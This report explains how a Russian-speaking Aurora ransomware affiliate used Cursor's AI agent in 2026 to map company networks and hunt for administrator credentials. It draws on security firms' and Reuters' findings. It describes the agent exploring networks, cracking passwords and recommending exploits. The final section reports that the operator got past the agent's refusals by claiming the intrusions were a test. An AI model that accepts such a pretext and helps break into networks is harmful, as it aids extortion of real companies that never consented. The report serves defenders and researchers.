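# The use of the Cursor AI agent in ransomware attacks on seven companies in 2026

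## Background: Cursor, AI agents and ransomware

In April and May 2026, Russian-speaking criminals used the AI agent in Cursor, a commercial tool for writing software, while breaking into at least seven companies. They worked under the name Aurora (also spelled Aur0ra), a group that extorts businesses with ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for restoring them. Their methods became known because they had left one of their servers open to the internet. Gambit Security, a firm in Tel Aviv, found the server and read 28 chat sessions between the hackers and the agent. Gambit and CloudSEK (2026), a security firm in Singapore, published their analyses on 27 August 2026, and Reuters reported the case the same day in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026).

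Gambit lists ten organisations in which the operator used the agent, while Reuters reported that at least seven companies were breached, as OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* notes. Reuters could not establish how much the agent contributed to each break-in. It is also unclear how many people gave the agent instructions, so "the operator" in this report may mean one person or several.

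### Cursor and its agent

Cursor is widely used business software in which developers write and edit code with the help of AI models. Its maker, Anysphere, has belonged to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, since August 2026. Amplifying, which keeps an index of AI coding tools, puts Cursor's revenue at about $4 billion in June 2026 and repeats Anysphere's statement that Cursor serves 60% of the Fortune 500.

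A chatbot answers in text, and a person has to carry out anything it recommends. An agent can use tools to act itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that Claude can only answer in text without tools. With them, it can read files, run commands and search the web, and it uses the result of each action to decide what to do next. Cursor's agent works on the same principle.

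Suppose a developer tells the agent that an online shop charges the wrong tax on some orders. The agent runs the shop's tests, traces the failures to one file, corrects a mistyped tax rate there and runs the tests again. If a test still fails, the agent uses the new error message to make another attempt. The developer gives only the first instruction, and the agent chooses every later step. Cursor's help page *Agent mode* similarly says that the user states a task in plain language and the agent works out what to read, what to change and how to check the result.

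A coding agent carries out many of its steps through the terminal, a text window from which a user can start nearly any program on a computer. This makes the agent useful for more than coding. For example, it can run a program that scans a network for other machines, read the output and choose the next command, just as it does when it runs software tests.

Cursor describes its agent as a combination of instructions that guide its behaviour, tools it can use, and a model that the customer picks. Cursor supplies the instructions and tools and tunes them for each model. The model often comes from another company, the model provider. A menu in the chat panel shows which model is active, and customers can also let Cursor's software select one for each request. Each provider sets its own price for the text its model processes and generates. As of December 2026, Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists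 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, and the cheapest plans do not include outside models. These terms are newer than the attacks and may differ from those the operator had in April.

In the sessions that Gambit read, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At every step, Anthropic's model composed the next command and Cursor's software ran it. The two firms also depended on each other commercially. Amplifying cites a report that Cursor at one point accounted for 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Aurora also used other models. Markovic (2026) reports in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* that the security firm Sophos later found traces of models from xAI and the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and of Composer, Cursor's own model.

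### An example network

To understand what the agent did for Aurora, readers need to know how an ordinary company network is laid out. An invented manufacturer, Pellworth Pumps, serves as an example here. It has 200 employees, an office and a factory.

Anna works in Pellworth's accounts department, two days a week from home. On those days she uses a VPN program on her laptop to open an encrypted connection to the VPN gateway, a device at the edge of the company's network. Once she enters her user name and password, her laptop can reach the company's internal machines almost as if it were in the office. If the password is the only check, anyone who has it can do the same from anywhere in the world.

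Behind the gateway, Active Directory controls what Anna can do. Most companies use this Microsoft system to manage accounts and permissions. It lists every employee account, computer and group, which together make up the domain, and it runs on servers called domain controllers. When Anna logs in, Active Directory checks her password and issues her laptop a ticket, a small piece of data that proves her identity to other machines for some hours. The file server checks the ticket and gives her access to the accounts folder but not the personnel folder. Some companies also use digital certificates to prove identity. Passwords, tickets and certificates are all credentials, and a thief who copies a valid ticket can act as Anna without knowing her password.

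Some accounts can do much more than others. Anna has an ordinary one. Ben, a technician, has an administrator account that lets him install programs and read any file on a handful of servers. Carla runs the IT department and is a domain administrator, so she can reset anyone's password, change anyone's permissions and install software on every Windows computer at both sites. Pellworth has two more machines that would interest a criminal. One is a powerful physical server that runs the company's mail, accounting and file servers as virtual machines (simulated computers). The other stores the backups.

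An intruder with Anna's password can get into the company's systems but do only limited harm. Most of the technical work in a ransomware attack is getting from an account like hers to one like Carla's, which would let the intruder stop the whole company.

### The course of an attack

The attackers first need a way in. At Pellworth that could be Anna's password, which a criminal has bought or tricked out of her, or an unpatched flaw in the VPN gateway. Stolen logins are now the leading problem, according to Sophos (2026), whose latest ransomware study put identity at the top for the first time in more than three years. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) summarises a separate Sophos analysis of 661 intrusions in 70 countries between November 2024 and October 2025, in which the attacks also centred on credentials.

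When attackers first get in, they do not know the network, so they have to find out which machines exist, where the backups are, what Anna's account can open and who the administrators are. Then they look for an account with more access. Ben may have left a password in a document on a shared drive, or an old server may have a known weakness that lets the attackers take it over and collect the credentials of whoever logged in there last. Each new account gives them access to more machines, which may hold further credentials, until they reach an account like Carla's.

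Aurora used the agent at this stage, to explore networks and gain permissions. Markovic reports that Sophos found the hackers gave agents VPN logins, targets and objectives, and that the agents then mapped the networks and searched for passwords with little further input. People carried out the first break-in and released the ransomware themselves. Gambit's findings are consistent with this. *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (Coker, 2026) summarises Gambit's account, in which the operator already had credentials or some other route into each victim's network before using the agent.

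Ransomware attackers usually copy data out of the network before they encrypt anything. A company with good backups can rebuild its servers without paying, but the attackers can still threaten to publish the stolen data, such as payroll records.

Attackers encrypt files quickly and late in the attack, often at night or at a weekend, when few people are watching. Ransomware is built to make recovery hard. CloudSEK found that Aurora's Windows version deletes the backup copies of files that Windows keeps, and that the version for virtual-machine servers shuts down every virtual machine before encrypting. At Pellworth, mail, accounts and shared files would all become unavailable at once. The ransomware leaves the physical server's system files alone, so the server would still start and the victim could read the ransom demand on it.

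The demand generally directs the victim to a private chat page, where the two sides bargain. In the one negotiation that CloudSEK read, the criminals opened with a sum, set a deadline and threatened to make the matter public once it passed. In the Aurora cases that became public, CloudSEK found that the announcement came no more than a couple of months after the first recorded access, and barely two weeks after it in the fastest case.

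### Groups, affiliates and leak sites

Breaking into networks and writing reliable encryption software take different skills, so criminals have split the work. In an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service, a core group develops the ransomware and runs the programme, while affiliates break into networks, use the software and share the ransom with the group. Check Point Research's *DFIR Report* (2026) describes The Gentlemen, a large ransomware-as-a-service group active in the same months. By April 2026 the group had publicly claimed more than 320 victims, and it offered its many affiliates ready-made encryption programs for Windows, Linux and several other systems.

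Access brokers only break in and sell the login to other criminals. CloudSEK considered whether the owner of the exposed server was an access broker, but concluded with high confidence that the owner was an Aurora affiliate. The records continue past the point at which a broker would sell, covering data theft, preparations for encryption and completed payments, and the ransomware was in the same directory.

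Aurora's split with its affiliates seems to vary between ransoms rather than follow the fixed commission usually described. CloudSEK traced cryptocurrency payments with the analysis firm TRM Labs and found splits of 35/65, 21/79, 46/54 and 40/60, with no ratio occurring twice. This fits what CloudSEK heard from its own contacts, who said that Aurora negotiates the affiliate's share for each victim, partly by the size of the ransom. CloudSEK cautions that money from both sides of a split sometimes flows into the same accounts later, so the first division may not be a clean one between group and affiliate.

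The group has a leak site, a website where it names victims and publishes stolen data. According to the security firm Arete, another ransomware group, RansomHub, used its site to threaten to release victims' data if they did not pay. Satter notes that a listing typically means the hackers asked for a ransom and did not get it. A leak site is therefore a poor measure of how many companies a group has attacked. Of the more than twenty organisations that CloudSEK counts as compromised by the Aurora affiliate, only four had appeared on the site by late August. The others may have paid or still been negotiating, or the attacks on them may have stalled before anyone demanded a ransom.

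### Timeline, April to December 2026

Headlines in August spoke of "SpaceX's Cursor", but Anysphere was still an independent company when the operator was using its agent.

- April: SpaceX obtained an option to buy Anysphere, according to Amplifying.
- 8 April: The first of the recorded sessions with the Cursor agent took place.
- 29 April: Ransomware.live's *Aurora*, a page that tracks the group's leak site, recorded its first victim and estimated that the attack had happened on 17 April.
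- 21 May: The recorded sessions ended, by the dating of Reuters and of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1661*. Coker gives 26 May.
- 16 June: SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Anysphere, as Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, reported.
- July: The affiliate's activity in CloudSEK's records came to an end. Parts of the chat data were still online.
- 14 August: The purchase took effect and Anysphere became a SpaceX subsidiary, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*.
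- 27 August: Gambit, CloudSEK and Reuters published their findings.
- 2 September: The security company Vali Cyber put the number of publicly tracked Aurora victims at 33.
- 22 September: Gambit described a separate campaign, in which agents attacked online retailers with almost no human supervision, in Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*.
- Late October: Ransomware.live counted 55 Aurora victims in 15 countries. Its total and Vali Cyber's may rest on different methods, but Aurora plainly went on naming companies after the August reports.
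- 2 November: Markovic reported Sophos's analysis, which drew on Cursor files that Sophos had recovered in late August.
- December: Cursor was on sale in a joint subscription with SpaceX's chatbot Grok and the social network X.

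## How the attacks were discovered and what the records show

According to CloudSEK (2026), Aurora's operator connected to victims' networks only through rented relay servers, mostly in Germany and the United States. Tracing the connections back from a victim would have led an investigator to a hosting company. However, the operator's own server was open to anyone who found its address.

### The open directory

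Anyone on the web could view the operator's entire Linux home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files, as a plain list of files without a password. People often set up such a listing to copy files quickly between machines, then forget to switch it off. CloudSEK does not explain why this one was running, but Satter reports that Gambit considers the exposure an accident. Aurora was barely known at the time. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) dates the first public details about the group to late May, when the recorded chats were ending.

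The operator kept a separate set of results for each organisation and named the files in a consistent pattern. If Pellworth Pumps had been a victim, its set might have included Anna's password, a copy of Carla's ticket, an export of the company's security settings and a map of which accounts could reach which machines. The directory also held the operator's command history, the chat logs from Cursor, Aurora's encryption programs for Windows and Linux, and attack code for at least a dozen software flaws. Most of that code was copied unchanged from published work, and several copies still carried their original authors' names.

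Some of these files are stronger evidence than others. A domain administrator's ticket on the operator's server is strong evidence of a break-in, because the operator could hardly have got it any other way. A command in the history proves only an attempt. The chat logs are the best evidence of what the operator wanted from the agent, and they include some of the agent's reasoning, but the agent's reports of success need checking. Gambit made a similar distinction in its September study of attacks on online retailers, where Sela lists logs and AI claims separately from the stolen data on the attacker's server and from the break-ins that Gambit verified on victims' websites.

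The directory is unlikely to be a forgery. The ransom note inside the encryption program matches Aurora's published note character for character. Four of the organisations in the files later appeared on Aurora's leak site with matching technical details, so a forger would have needed to know about them before Aurora announced them.

### How the investigators worked

Gambit focused on the agent, reading the 28 chat sessions to work out what the operator asked for, what the agent tried and how often it failed. CloudSEK studied the whole directory and reconstructed the operator's activity from April to July, when Cursor was one of many tools the operator used. CloudSEK also recovered a key from the encryption program. The key gave it access to a concluded ransom negotiation, which led it to investigate the payments.

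Reuters itself read parts of the chat data. Neither security firm had named the victims, but Reuters identified six of them. None of the six replied to its requests for comment. Reuters could not determine whether every break-in had led to data theft and attempted extortion.

Sophos joined later, with the Cursor files it recovered in late August. Markovic does not say where Sophos found them. If they came from outside the open directory, they are the only evidence about the agent's work that does not depend on that directory.

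### Whether Gambit and CloudSEK used the same server

Press accounts differ on whether the two firms examined the same server. The Hacker News calls the analyses independent and mentions only "exposed infrastructure". Satter treats the data in both reports as coming from one server, and Markovic writes that both were apparently based on the same open directory. If the firms examined different servers, their reports would corroborate each other and it might be possible to add their victim counts together, whereas reports on the same server would be two readings of the same evidence.

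The technical traces in the two reports support Satter and Markovic. Security firms publish traces such as network addresses and digital fingerprints of malicious files so that defenders can search their own systems for them. Gurucul's *Aurora ransomware targets ESXi, abuses Cursor Agent for exploitation* (2026), a digest with the same title as Gambit's report, reproduces Gambit's list, which includes six of the eight network addresses that CloudSEK published. The fingerprint of the Linux encryption program is also identical, so both firms examined the same file. Both give the same address for Aurora's negotiation site, but this is weaker evidence because other affiliates may also use that site. Coker reports that Gambit, like CloudSEK, found a custom tool for locating servers that run virtual machines.

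Gambit and CloudSEK both had Cursor chat logs from an exposed Aurora server, and the logs covered overlapping months. The firms could have collected these traces from two different machines used by the same operator, but a single server is a much simpler explanation. Gambit evidently had other material as well. Its list has 21 addresses, 15 of which are missing from CloudSEK's, and the article *AI coding agent as a tool for real attacks* mentions that Gambit evaluated additional infrastructure belonging to the group.

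### The number of victims

The published figures range from four to more than twenty because they count different things.

| Investigator | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters (Satter) | At least 7 | Companies that the hackers breached with the agent's help |
| Gambit (Coker) | 10 | Organisations against which the operator used the agent |
| CloudSEK | More than 20 | Organisations in nine countries that the operator compromised, with or without AI |
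| CloudSEK | 17 | Those among the twenty-odd where the operator gained domain-level or interactive access |
| CloudSEK | 4 | Those among the twenty-odd that later appeared on the leak site |
| Gambit, second cluster (Coker) | 8 | Organisations in six countries, linked to an Aurora operator with medium confidence |

Reuters's count of seven companies is a minimum, so it is compatible with Gambit's count of ten. Reuters read only portions of the chats and may have been unable to confirm the other three cases. Or the agent may have failed in those three. Gambit found that most of the agent's commands missed their objective at the first attempt and that some tasks never succeeded. But all ten were breaches in the sense that the operator already had a way into each network, regardless of what the agent achieved.

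It is less clear how far Gambit's ten targets overlap with CloudSEK's twenty-odd. The security firm UVCyber describes the ten as "additional" targets, which would bring the total above thirty. But if Gambit and CloudSEK used the same server, most of the ten should be among the organisations that CloudSEK counted. The types of company are consistent with this overlap. CloudSEK names manufacturing as the largest sector, followed by fields that include pharmaceutical and chemical distribution, and the companies that Reuters identified include manufacturers, a Belgian chemical company and an Argentine distributor of medicines. CloudSEK did not state how many of its cases involved AI. If its cases include all of Gambit's ten, the chats document the agent's use in fewer than half of the operator's known break-ins.

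CloudSEK's figure of seventeen is a better measure of serious intrusions than its total. CloudSEK does not define its terms, but interactive access normally means that an intruder can log in to a machine and use it as if sitting at it, while domain-level access extends to the network's central system of accounts. In the remaining cases, the operator may have had little more than a working password. For example, CloudSEK's table of sectors records only that the operator had confirmed that domain credentials were valid in waste management. CloudSEK also found that the operator's attempt failed completely at one organisation, which a different ransomware group had broken into about a year earlier.

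Gambit's second cluster, a group of attacks with enough in common, such as tools or servers, to suggest the same attackers, involved eight organisations in Israel, Germany, Austria, Spain, the United States and Argentina. Gurucul's digest describes different methods from those in the Cursor sessions, with the attackers taking control of database servers and copying stolen data to cloud storage. Neither Coker nor Gurucul connects the cluster with Cursor, so these eight should not count as AI-assisted attacks. "Medium confidence" means that Gambit found the link to Aurora plausible but could not rule out other explanations.

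If all of Gambit's cases are also in CloudSEK's files, the attackers hit a little over twenty organisations. If none are, they hit close to forty, but the signs of a shared server make that improbable.

All these figures are smaller than the 55 victims that Ransomware.live listed for the whole group by late October. Satter presents CloudSEK's twenty as Aurora's victims overall, whereas CloudSEK attributes them to one affiliate. The description on Ransomware.live's page confuses the group with older malware of the same name, which has circulated since 2022 and is written in the programming language Go. CloudSEK found that the group's encryption programs are written entirely in Zig. The mistake does not seem to have affected Ransomware.live's count, which begins in April 2026.

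### When the operator used the agent

The recorded chats run from 8 April to 21 May according to Satter, while Coker says the agent's use ended on 26 May. The two end dates may refer to different events, such as the last chat and the last activity that followed from it, or one may be an error. Reuters had read part of the logs itself, so 21 May is better supported as the end of the chats.

The accounts differ more about the months after May. CloudSEK's records run from April to July, and the firm writes that Cursor was in active use "in the final weeks". Read literally, this means June or July, after the chats that Gambit and Reuters describe had ended. The dating affects CloudSEK's conclusion that the operator was "increasingly leaning" on the AI assistant to plan new attacks. If the operator used the agent for six weeks, stopped in May and continued to attack companies until July, the operator's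 reliance on it would have decreased.

CloudSEK may have meant the final weeks of one log. Alternatively, Gambit may have copied the server in late May, in which case its copy of the chats would end then whatever the operator did afterwards. This second explanation is somewhat less likely because the chat data was still online in July and Reuters also says it ends on 21 May.

Still, Sophos's evidence makes it likely that someone at Aurora continued to use Cursor after May, though only the six weeks up to 21 May have firm dates. Sophos found that the hackers at first used Anthropic's models almost exclusively and then added others. Gambit's sessions ran on an Anthropic model, so they could be the early part of a longer period of use. This explanation does not fit perfectly, because Sophos suggests that the hackers added other models as they moved from building tools to conducting intrusions,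 and Gambit's sessions already record intrusions.

### Who the hackers were

CloudSEK has high confidence that the operator speaks Russian. Hackers often use tools that other people wrote, so the language of a tool is weak evidence of its user's language. CloudSEK therefore looked at the attack plans in Cursor, session notes and documentation of home-made tools that the operator had written personally, all of which were in Russian. Sophos found some typing slips in Cyrillic letters in the operators' logs. These slips happen when someone types a command while the keyboard is still set to Cyrillic, and someone pretending to be Russian might not think to fake them.

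The choice of targets is further evidence for this. In three months of target lists, scans and records of successful access, CloudSEK found no network or web domain belonging to the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), an association of former Soviet republics that includes Russia. CloudSEK's own contacts also said that Aurora avoids these countries. Many Russian-speaking ransomware groups follow the same rule, and the usual explanation is that local police are less likely to pursue criminals who attack only foreign targets.

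None of this connects the attacks with the Russian state. Millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, and speaking it doesn't establish someone's citizenship or employer. Criminals who fear the local police have good reason to avoid local victims, whether or not they have any contact with the government. Evidence of state involvement might include instructions from officials, targets with value for intelligence services, or servers that known government hackers also use. CloudSEK instead describes an opportunist who attacked for money, using whatever access was available, in industries from food to luxury goods. An official may still have known about the operator and chosen not to act, but nothing in the published findings suggests it.

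The term "affiliate" describes a business relationship with Aurora and is not evidence of government ties. CloudSEK could tell that the operator was more than an access broker because the files covered later stages of each attack, and the matching ransom note and leak-site entries identify Aurora as the partner. It is less certain how close the operator was to the group's core. Sophos, which calls the group GOLD OGRE, has high confidence that the group used AI to test whether its tools could evade security software, then gave similar technology to its associates for attacks. On this account, the core group was also experimenting with AI, and some of the people instructing agents may have belonged to it.

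It is also unclear how many people carried out the attacks. CloudSEK describes one operator who followed the same steps in the same order and named files the same way against every target. But a small team with a shared routine could leave the same traces, and Satter refers more cautiously to "one or more" hackers.

Ya Libnan's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals of Israeli startup used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack* (2026) reprints an early version of the Reuters article under a garbled headline that appears to place the hackers at an Israeli company. That company, Gambit, actually discovered the hackers.

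### Warnings to victims and the firms' interests

Any other criminal who found the open directory could also have taken the victims' stolen passwords. Unlike copied tickets, which expire within hours, passwords work until someone changes them. CloudSEK says that before publishing its report, it began to notify the organisations not yet listed on the leak site, directly or through national computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with cyberattacks. It held the report back until 27 August to allow time for this. CloudSEK wrote only that it had "initiated" the notifications, so it is unclear how many victims had received a warning by then.

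CloudSEK also withheld the names of victims whose cases were not yet public. Reuters named several companies it had identified from the chats. None of the six companies it contacted replied, so its account of their break-ins is based on the attackers' own files.

Gambit, CloudSEK and Sophos all sell security services, and reports of criminals using AI agents are good publicity for them. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Reuters that AI-assisted hacking was the new normal, but ten targets of one ransomware group are far too few to establish that. The detailed findings from Gambit and CloudSEK are more restrained. Gambit reported that the agent failed frequently, and CloudSEK described an operator who relied mainly on conventional tools. Reuters, which doesn't sell security products, saw in the logs that the hackers had given the agent orders during real break-ins.

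## What the agent did inside the companies' networks

According to Coker, the operator gave the agent a working login or an existing connection, and the agent then explored the network and tried to gain higher permissions. The agent did not choose Aurora's victims or make the first break-in.

### Connecting to the network

According to Coker, the operator told the agent to install a VPN program, configure it and connect with credentials that the operator supplied. In other cases, the agent used a relay that already led into the victim's network. *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists "VPN access" among the things that the agent reportedly sped up, but Coker does not describe the agent breaking through VPN gateways.

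At Pellworth Pumps, the invented manufacturer, this would mean installing the program that Anna uses at home and logging in with her stolen password. The work is tedious because companies use different VPN products with different settings, but it doesn't require defeating any security measures. The login would look like one of Anna's in the gateway's records.

One message in the chat logs could be misread in the same way. Satter quotes the agent as writing "Great! VPN connected successfully!" after the attackers got into an Argentine company. If the operator supplied the login there too, as Gambit's general account suggests, the agent was reporting that it had logged in with a password someone had stolen earlier.

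How the operator obtained the logins is mostly unknown. On the server, CloudSEK found a toolkit for attacking one manufacturer's firewalls, which many companies use as VPN gateways. The operator had rebuilt the toolkit extensively and may have used it to gain some of the access. The Hacker News, citing research by Black Hills Information Security, describes a different Aurora attack in which the attackers flooded employees' inboxes with email and then phoned them, posing as the IT help desk. They offered to fix the problem and used the call to set up remote access.

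### Exploring the network

Once connected, the agent looked for other machines. At Pellworth, a scan would find the file server, the domain controllers, the office computers and perhaps some forgotten equipment in the factory. An intruder can't tell in advance which of these matter, so the first step is to list the machines on the network and note which ones respond.

The operator also asked the agent what a particular account was allowed to do. Anna can open the accounts folder, but permissions in Active Directory also work indirectly. She might belong to a group that someone once allowed to manage an old server, and Ben might log in to that server every week. Anyone who controls the server could then steal Ben's credentials, so Anna's account has a route to Ben's that nobody at Pellworth planned. Large networks contain thousands of such relationships. The agent ran software that collects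 them and searches for a chain that ends at an administrator like Carla, and it reported the results.

The exploration also helped with the later extortion. Markovic describes an instruction, obtained by Sophos, for the agent to find the victim's backup servers, storage devices and virtual-machine systems. Attackers need to know where these are if they want to stop a company from operating and prevent its recovery.

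### Trying to gain higher permissions

The simplest way to get into a more powerful account is to find its password saved somewhere. Sophos found that the agents searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords. If Ben had saved his password in a document, as in the earlier example, this search would find it.

Windows networks also store and transmit passwords in scrambled form. An attacker who obtains a scrambled password can have a computer scramble millions of guesses and look for a match. This method quickly finds short or common passwords but may never find a long random one. In one of the chats that Reuters read, the agent proposed trying it.

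Other tasks were meant to let the attackers impersonate a server or an employee. In one type of attack, the intruder gets a server to identify itself and passes its proof of identity on to a second machine, which then treats the intruder as the server. Another type exploits careless settings in the system that issues a company's digital certificates. If Pellworth's system let employees choose the name on a certificate, the attackers could use Anna's account to obtain one that identified its holder as Carla. They would then have Carla's access without learning her password.

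The agent also looked for machines with known weaknesses. It found one in the network of Teckentrup, a German garage door maker, and recommended a well-known malicious tool for attacking it. Satter reports that the agent rated the chance of success as "VERY HIGH", but does not say whether the attack worked.

Satter (2026), in *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX's Cursor AI Tool to Hack 7 Companies*, the later version of the Reuters article, cites Gambit's finding that the agent carried out hundreds of malicious operations. Even two hundred would average about seven in each of the 28 sessions. So many of the agent's commands failed that the figure cannot be read as hundreds of successful operations.

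### How the operator directed the agent

The operator mostly wrote short orders, such as "We need any administrator account," which Gambit quotes. The agent replied with longer, cheerful messages full of emojis.

Sometimes the operator gave the agent only a goal, such as finding out an account's rights, and the agent chose the method. At other times the operator named the tool to use or told the agent to follow an attack plan from an earlier session. CloudSEK found one such plan on the server, which the operator had drafted in Russian with Cursor. It was a complete plan for attacking a company's certificate system.

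The agent also proposed next steps. *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for Attacks on Corporate Networks*, an article from the trade site IT-Daily, describes numbered lists of options, tailored to the network, from which the attackers only had to pick one. This reduces the knowledge an attacker needs, because someone who could never have devised the options may still be able to choose sensibly among them, particularly if the agent explains each one and estimates its chances of success.

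At Pellworth, a session might begin with the operator giving the agent Anna's login and asking what she can access. The agent connects, looks up her account and reports that she can read the accounts folder and log in to one old server. It suggests searching the folder for passwords, checking the server for known flaws or examining the certificate system. The operator picks the folder, where the agent finds a spreadsheet with a password that no longer works. It reports this and moves on to the server. An hour later, it has either reached Ben's account or written a summary of everything it tried.

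According to the IT-Daily article, the attackers also gave the agent standing rules that forbade several risky actions, including anything that would lock users out of their accounts. Many companies lock an account after a few wrong passwords. If the agent had guessed passwords carelessly at Pellworth, twenty employees might have called Carla's department the next morning because they could not log in. The other forbidden actions involved unusual requests or changes in Active Directory, which security staff often watch for.

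At least one instruction of this kind looks like a correction. In the messages that Sophos obtained, an operator told the agent not to guess at domain administrators' passwords "anymore" and to find "less noisy" methods, so the agent had evidently been guessing them. It could run the attacks but did not reliably choose discreet methods by itself, and the operator knew enough about how companies detect intruders to correct it.

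### Failures and second attempts

According to the Gambit researchers Coker quotes, most commands failed at the first attempt, and the agent then changed the command or script and tried again, often several times. Some tasks eventually succeeded, but for others the operator received only a report of the attempts.

Neither Coker nor the IT-Daily article gives a figure beyond "the majority", or a count of the tasks that eventually succeeded. The failure rate for commands is a poor guide to the failure rate for tasks, because the agent could retry with little effort. If each attempt at a task had a 40% chance of success, the first would usually fail, but the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 92%. This calculation overstates the agent's chances because it treats the attempts as independent. If Pellworth's certificate system is configured securely, for example, the fifth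 variation of an attack on it will fail for the same reason as the first.

Commands can also fail for reasons unrelated to the victim's defences, such as typing errors, missing programs or machines that are switched off. CloudSEK records one certificate attack that failed because the operator's own system could not look up the address of a machine in the victim's network. An agent that reads the error message and adjusts can often get past such obstacles.

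Sophos describes the agents as more capable than Gambit does. According to Markovic's summary of Sophos's account, the agents moved from machine to machine with little human input and gained control of the domain in some networks. Three of those victims later appeared on Aurora's leak site. But CloudSEK noticed "unusually sustained" back-and-forth between the operator and Cursor in the sessions it recovered.

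These accounts can be reconciled, because an agent can fail at most of its commands and still need little help if it retries on its own. The firms may also have read sessions with different models. The sessions Gambit read ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Reuters calls more basic than Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Gambit's finding therefore describes one older model in the spring of 2026 and is a poor guide to how often a current model would fail.

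### What people did themselves

People carried out the first break-in and placed the ransomware themselves. CloudSEK's evidence supports Sophos's account of how the ransomware was placed. The operator manually copied the encryption programs to machines from which they could spread.

The agent's part in stealing data is less clear. CloudSEK describes a script that packed victims' files into large archives for copying, but does not connect it with Cursor. Coker and the IT-Daily article also leave data theft out of their lists of the agent's tasks, but these are summaries, so the omission is fairly weak evidence that the agent was not involved. Nothing published shows the agent copying a victim's files out of the network or taking part in the ransom negotiations.

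None of the investigators explains why the attackers did the encryption themselves instead of leaving it to the agent. One plausible reason is that mistakes at that stage can ruin the attack. An agent that fails to crack a password loses a few minutes, but one that starts encrypting too early alerts the whole company, and one that damages files beyond repair leaves the criminals with nothing to sell back. In a separate case, one of the attacks on online retailers that Sela described, the agent's own cleanup routine destroyed the victim's data.

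The operator could also explore networks and gain permissions without the agent. CloudSEK found conventional programs for all of this work, along with custom scripts and a private collection of add-ons, one of which gathered passwords saved in web browsers. So the agent was taking over work the operator already had a routine for. But if the hackers first used AI to build tools, as Sophos suggests, a script that looks like the operator's own work may have come from an earlier session with a model.

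*3AM Hits European Schools*, an analysis by Baciu that the security firm Bitdefender published in November 2026, describes a ransomware attack in which, as with Aurora, a person at a keyboard did part of the work and an AI agent did the rest. Bitdefender had not investigated a hybrid attack of this kind before.

### How much faster the agent made the attacks

Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, said in a Reuters article reprinted by Ya Libnan that the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster" because it spares the attackers manual steps. This is the only published estimate of the agent's benefit to them.

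This is an informed guess by someone who had studied the chats, made without a comparison group. To measure the effect, Gambit would need to know how long the same operator took to attack similar networks without the agent. CloudSEK's timestamped records might make that comparison possible, but CloudSEK did not say which victims the operator attacked with AI help. Even with that information, the comparison could underestimate how much the agent helped if the operator turned to it mainly when a network proved difficult, because those attacks would have taken longer anyway.

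The phrase "50 percent faster" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the operator does 50 percent more work per hour, which would cut a ten-hour task to about 6.7 hours. Or it may mean that the task takes half as long, which would cut it to five hours.

Under either reading, the agent saves time only on the tasks it is used for. Suppose the attack on Pellworth takes the criminals 100 hours. They use the agent for the 30 hours they spend exploring the network and gaining permissions, but not for the 70 they spend obtaining Anna's password, copying data, encrypting the servers and negotiating.

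| Sela's figure | Ten-hour task, if the rate of work rises by this much | Ten-hour task, if this share of the time is saved | Whole 100-hour attack, under the two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7 hours | 7 hours | 93.1 or 91 hours |
| 40% | 7.1 hours | 6 hours | 91.4 or 88 hours |
| 50% | 6.7 hours | 5 hours | 90 or 85 hours |

The whole attack becomes only 7 to 15% shorter. Even if the agent finished its part instantly, the criminals would still need 70 hours for the rest. The division into 30 and 70 hours is invented, but with any division, the agent cannot save more time than its part of the work used to take.

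The total length of an attack changes even less, because much of an extortion attempt is waiting. CloudSEK's fastest public case lasted barely two weeks. If the attackers had spent two of those days exploring the network, an agent that halved this time would have brought the announcement forward by one day.

However, those hours can matter more to the victim than one would expect from the percentages, because they come while the company can still stop the attack. If an intruder logs in to Pellworth's network at midnight and needs ten hours to reach Carla's account, her staff, who arrive at eight, have two hours to notice. With the agent's help, the intruder reaches the account before they arrive under every reading of Sela's estimate, though only about twenty minutes before in the slowest case.

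While the agent works through a list of machines, the operator can also attend to another victim, an advantage that the speed of a single attack doesn't measure. Two sessions running side by side could double the number of networks one person attacks, even if neither attack went any faster. None of the published accounts establishes whether Aurora's operator worked this way.

Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) supports Sela's estimate in direction but not in size. It concludes that AI is making familiar kinds of attack faster, while evidence of entirely new kinds remains limited. In one of its examples, another group of attackers used agents to test ways around security software faster than a human developer could have. Aurora's agent also used known methods, so a gain in speed is plausible, but the report doesn't establish whether the gain was 30%, 50% or much less.

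Reuters gave no figure and could not determine how far the agent's help had made the break-ins possible. The IT-Daily article attributes a similar caveat to Gambit, but in the Reuters article it comes from Reuters itself. The chats record what the agent tried and reported, but the operator had other tools and could have completed a step outside Cursor. The victims' system logs might show which attempt gave the attackers control.

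## How the hackers deceived the agent

The operator told the agent that the attacks were a simulation, but the networks belonged to working companies that had not agreed to any test. According to Satter, Gambit found that this claim persuaded the agent to steal credentials and take over important accounts.

### The refusals

In the full Reuters text, which Ya Libnan reprints, Sela says that the agent refused a handful of times and that the operator almost always overcame these refusals by stressing that the hack was part of a test. Even if "a handful" means ten, at least 18 of the 28 sessions contained no refusal.

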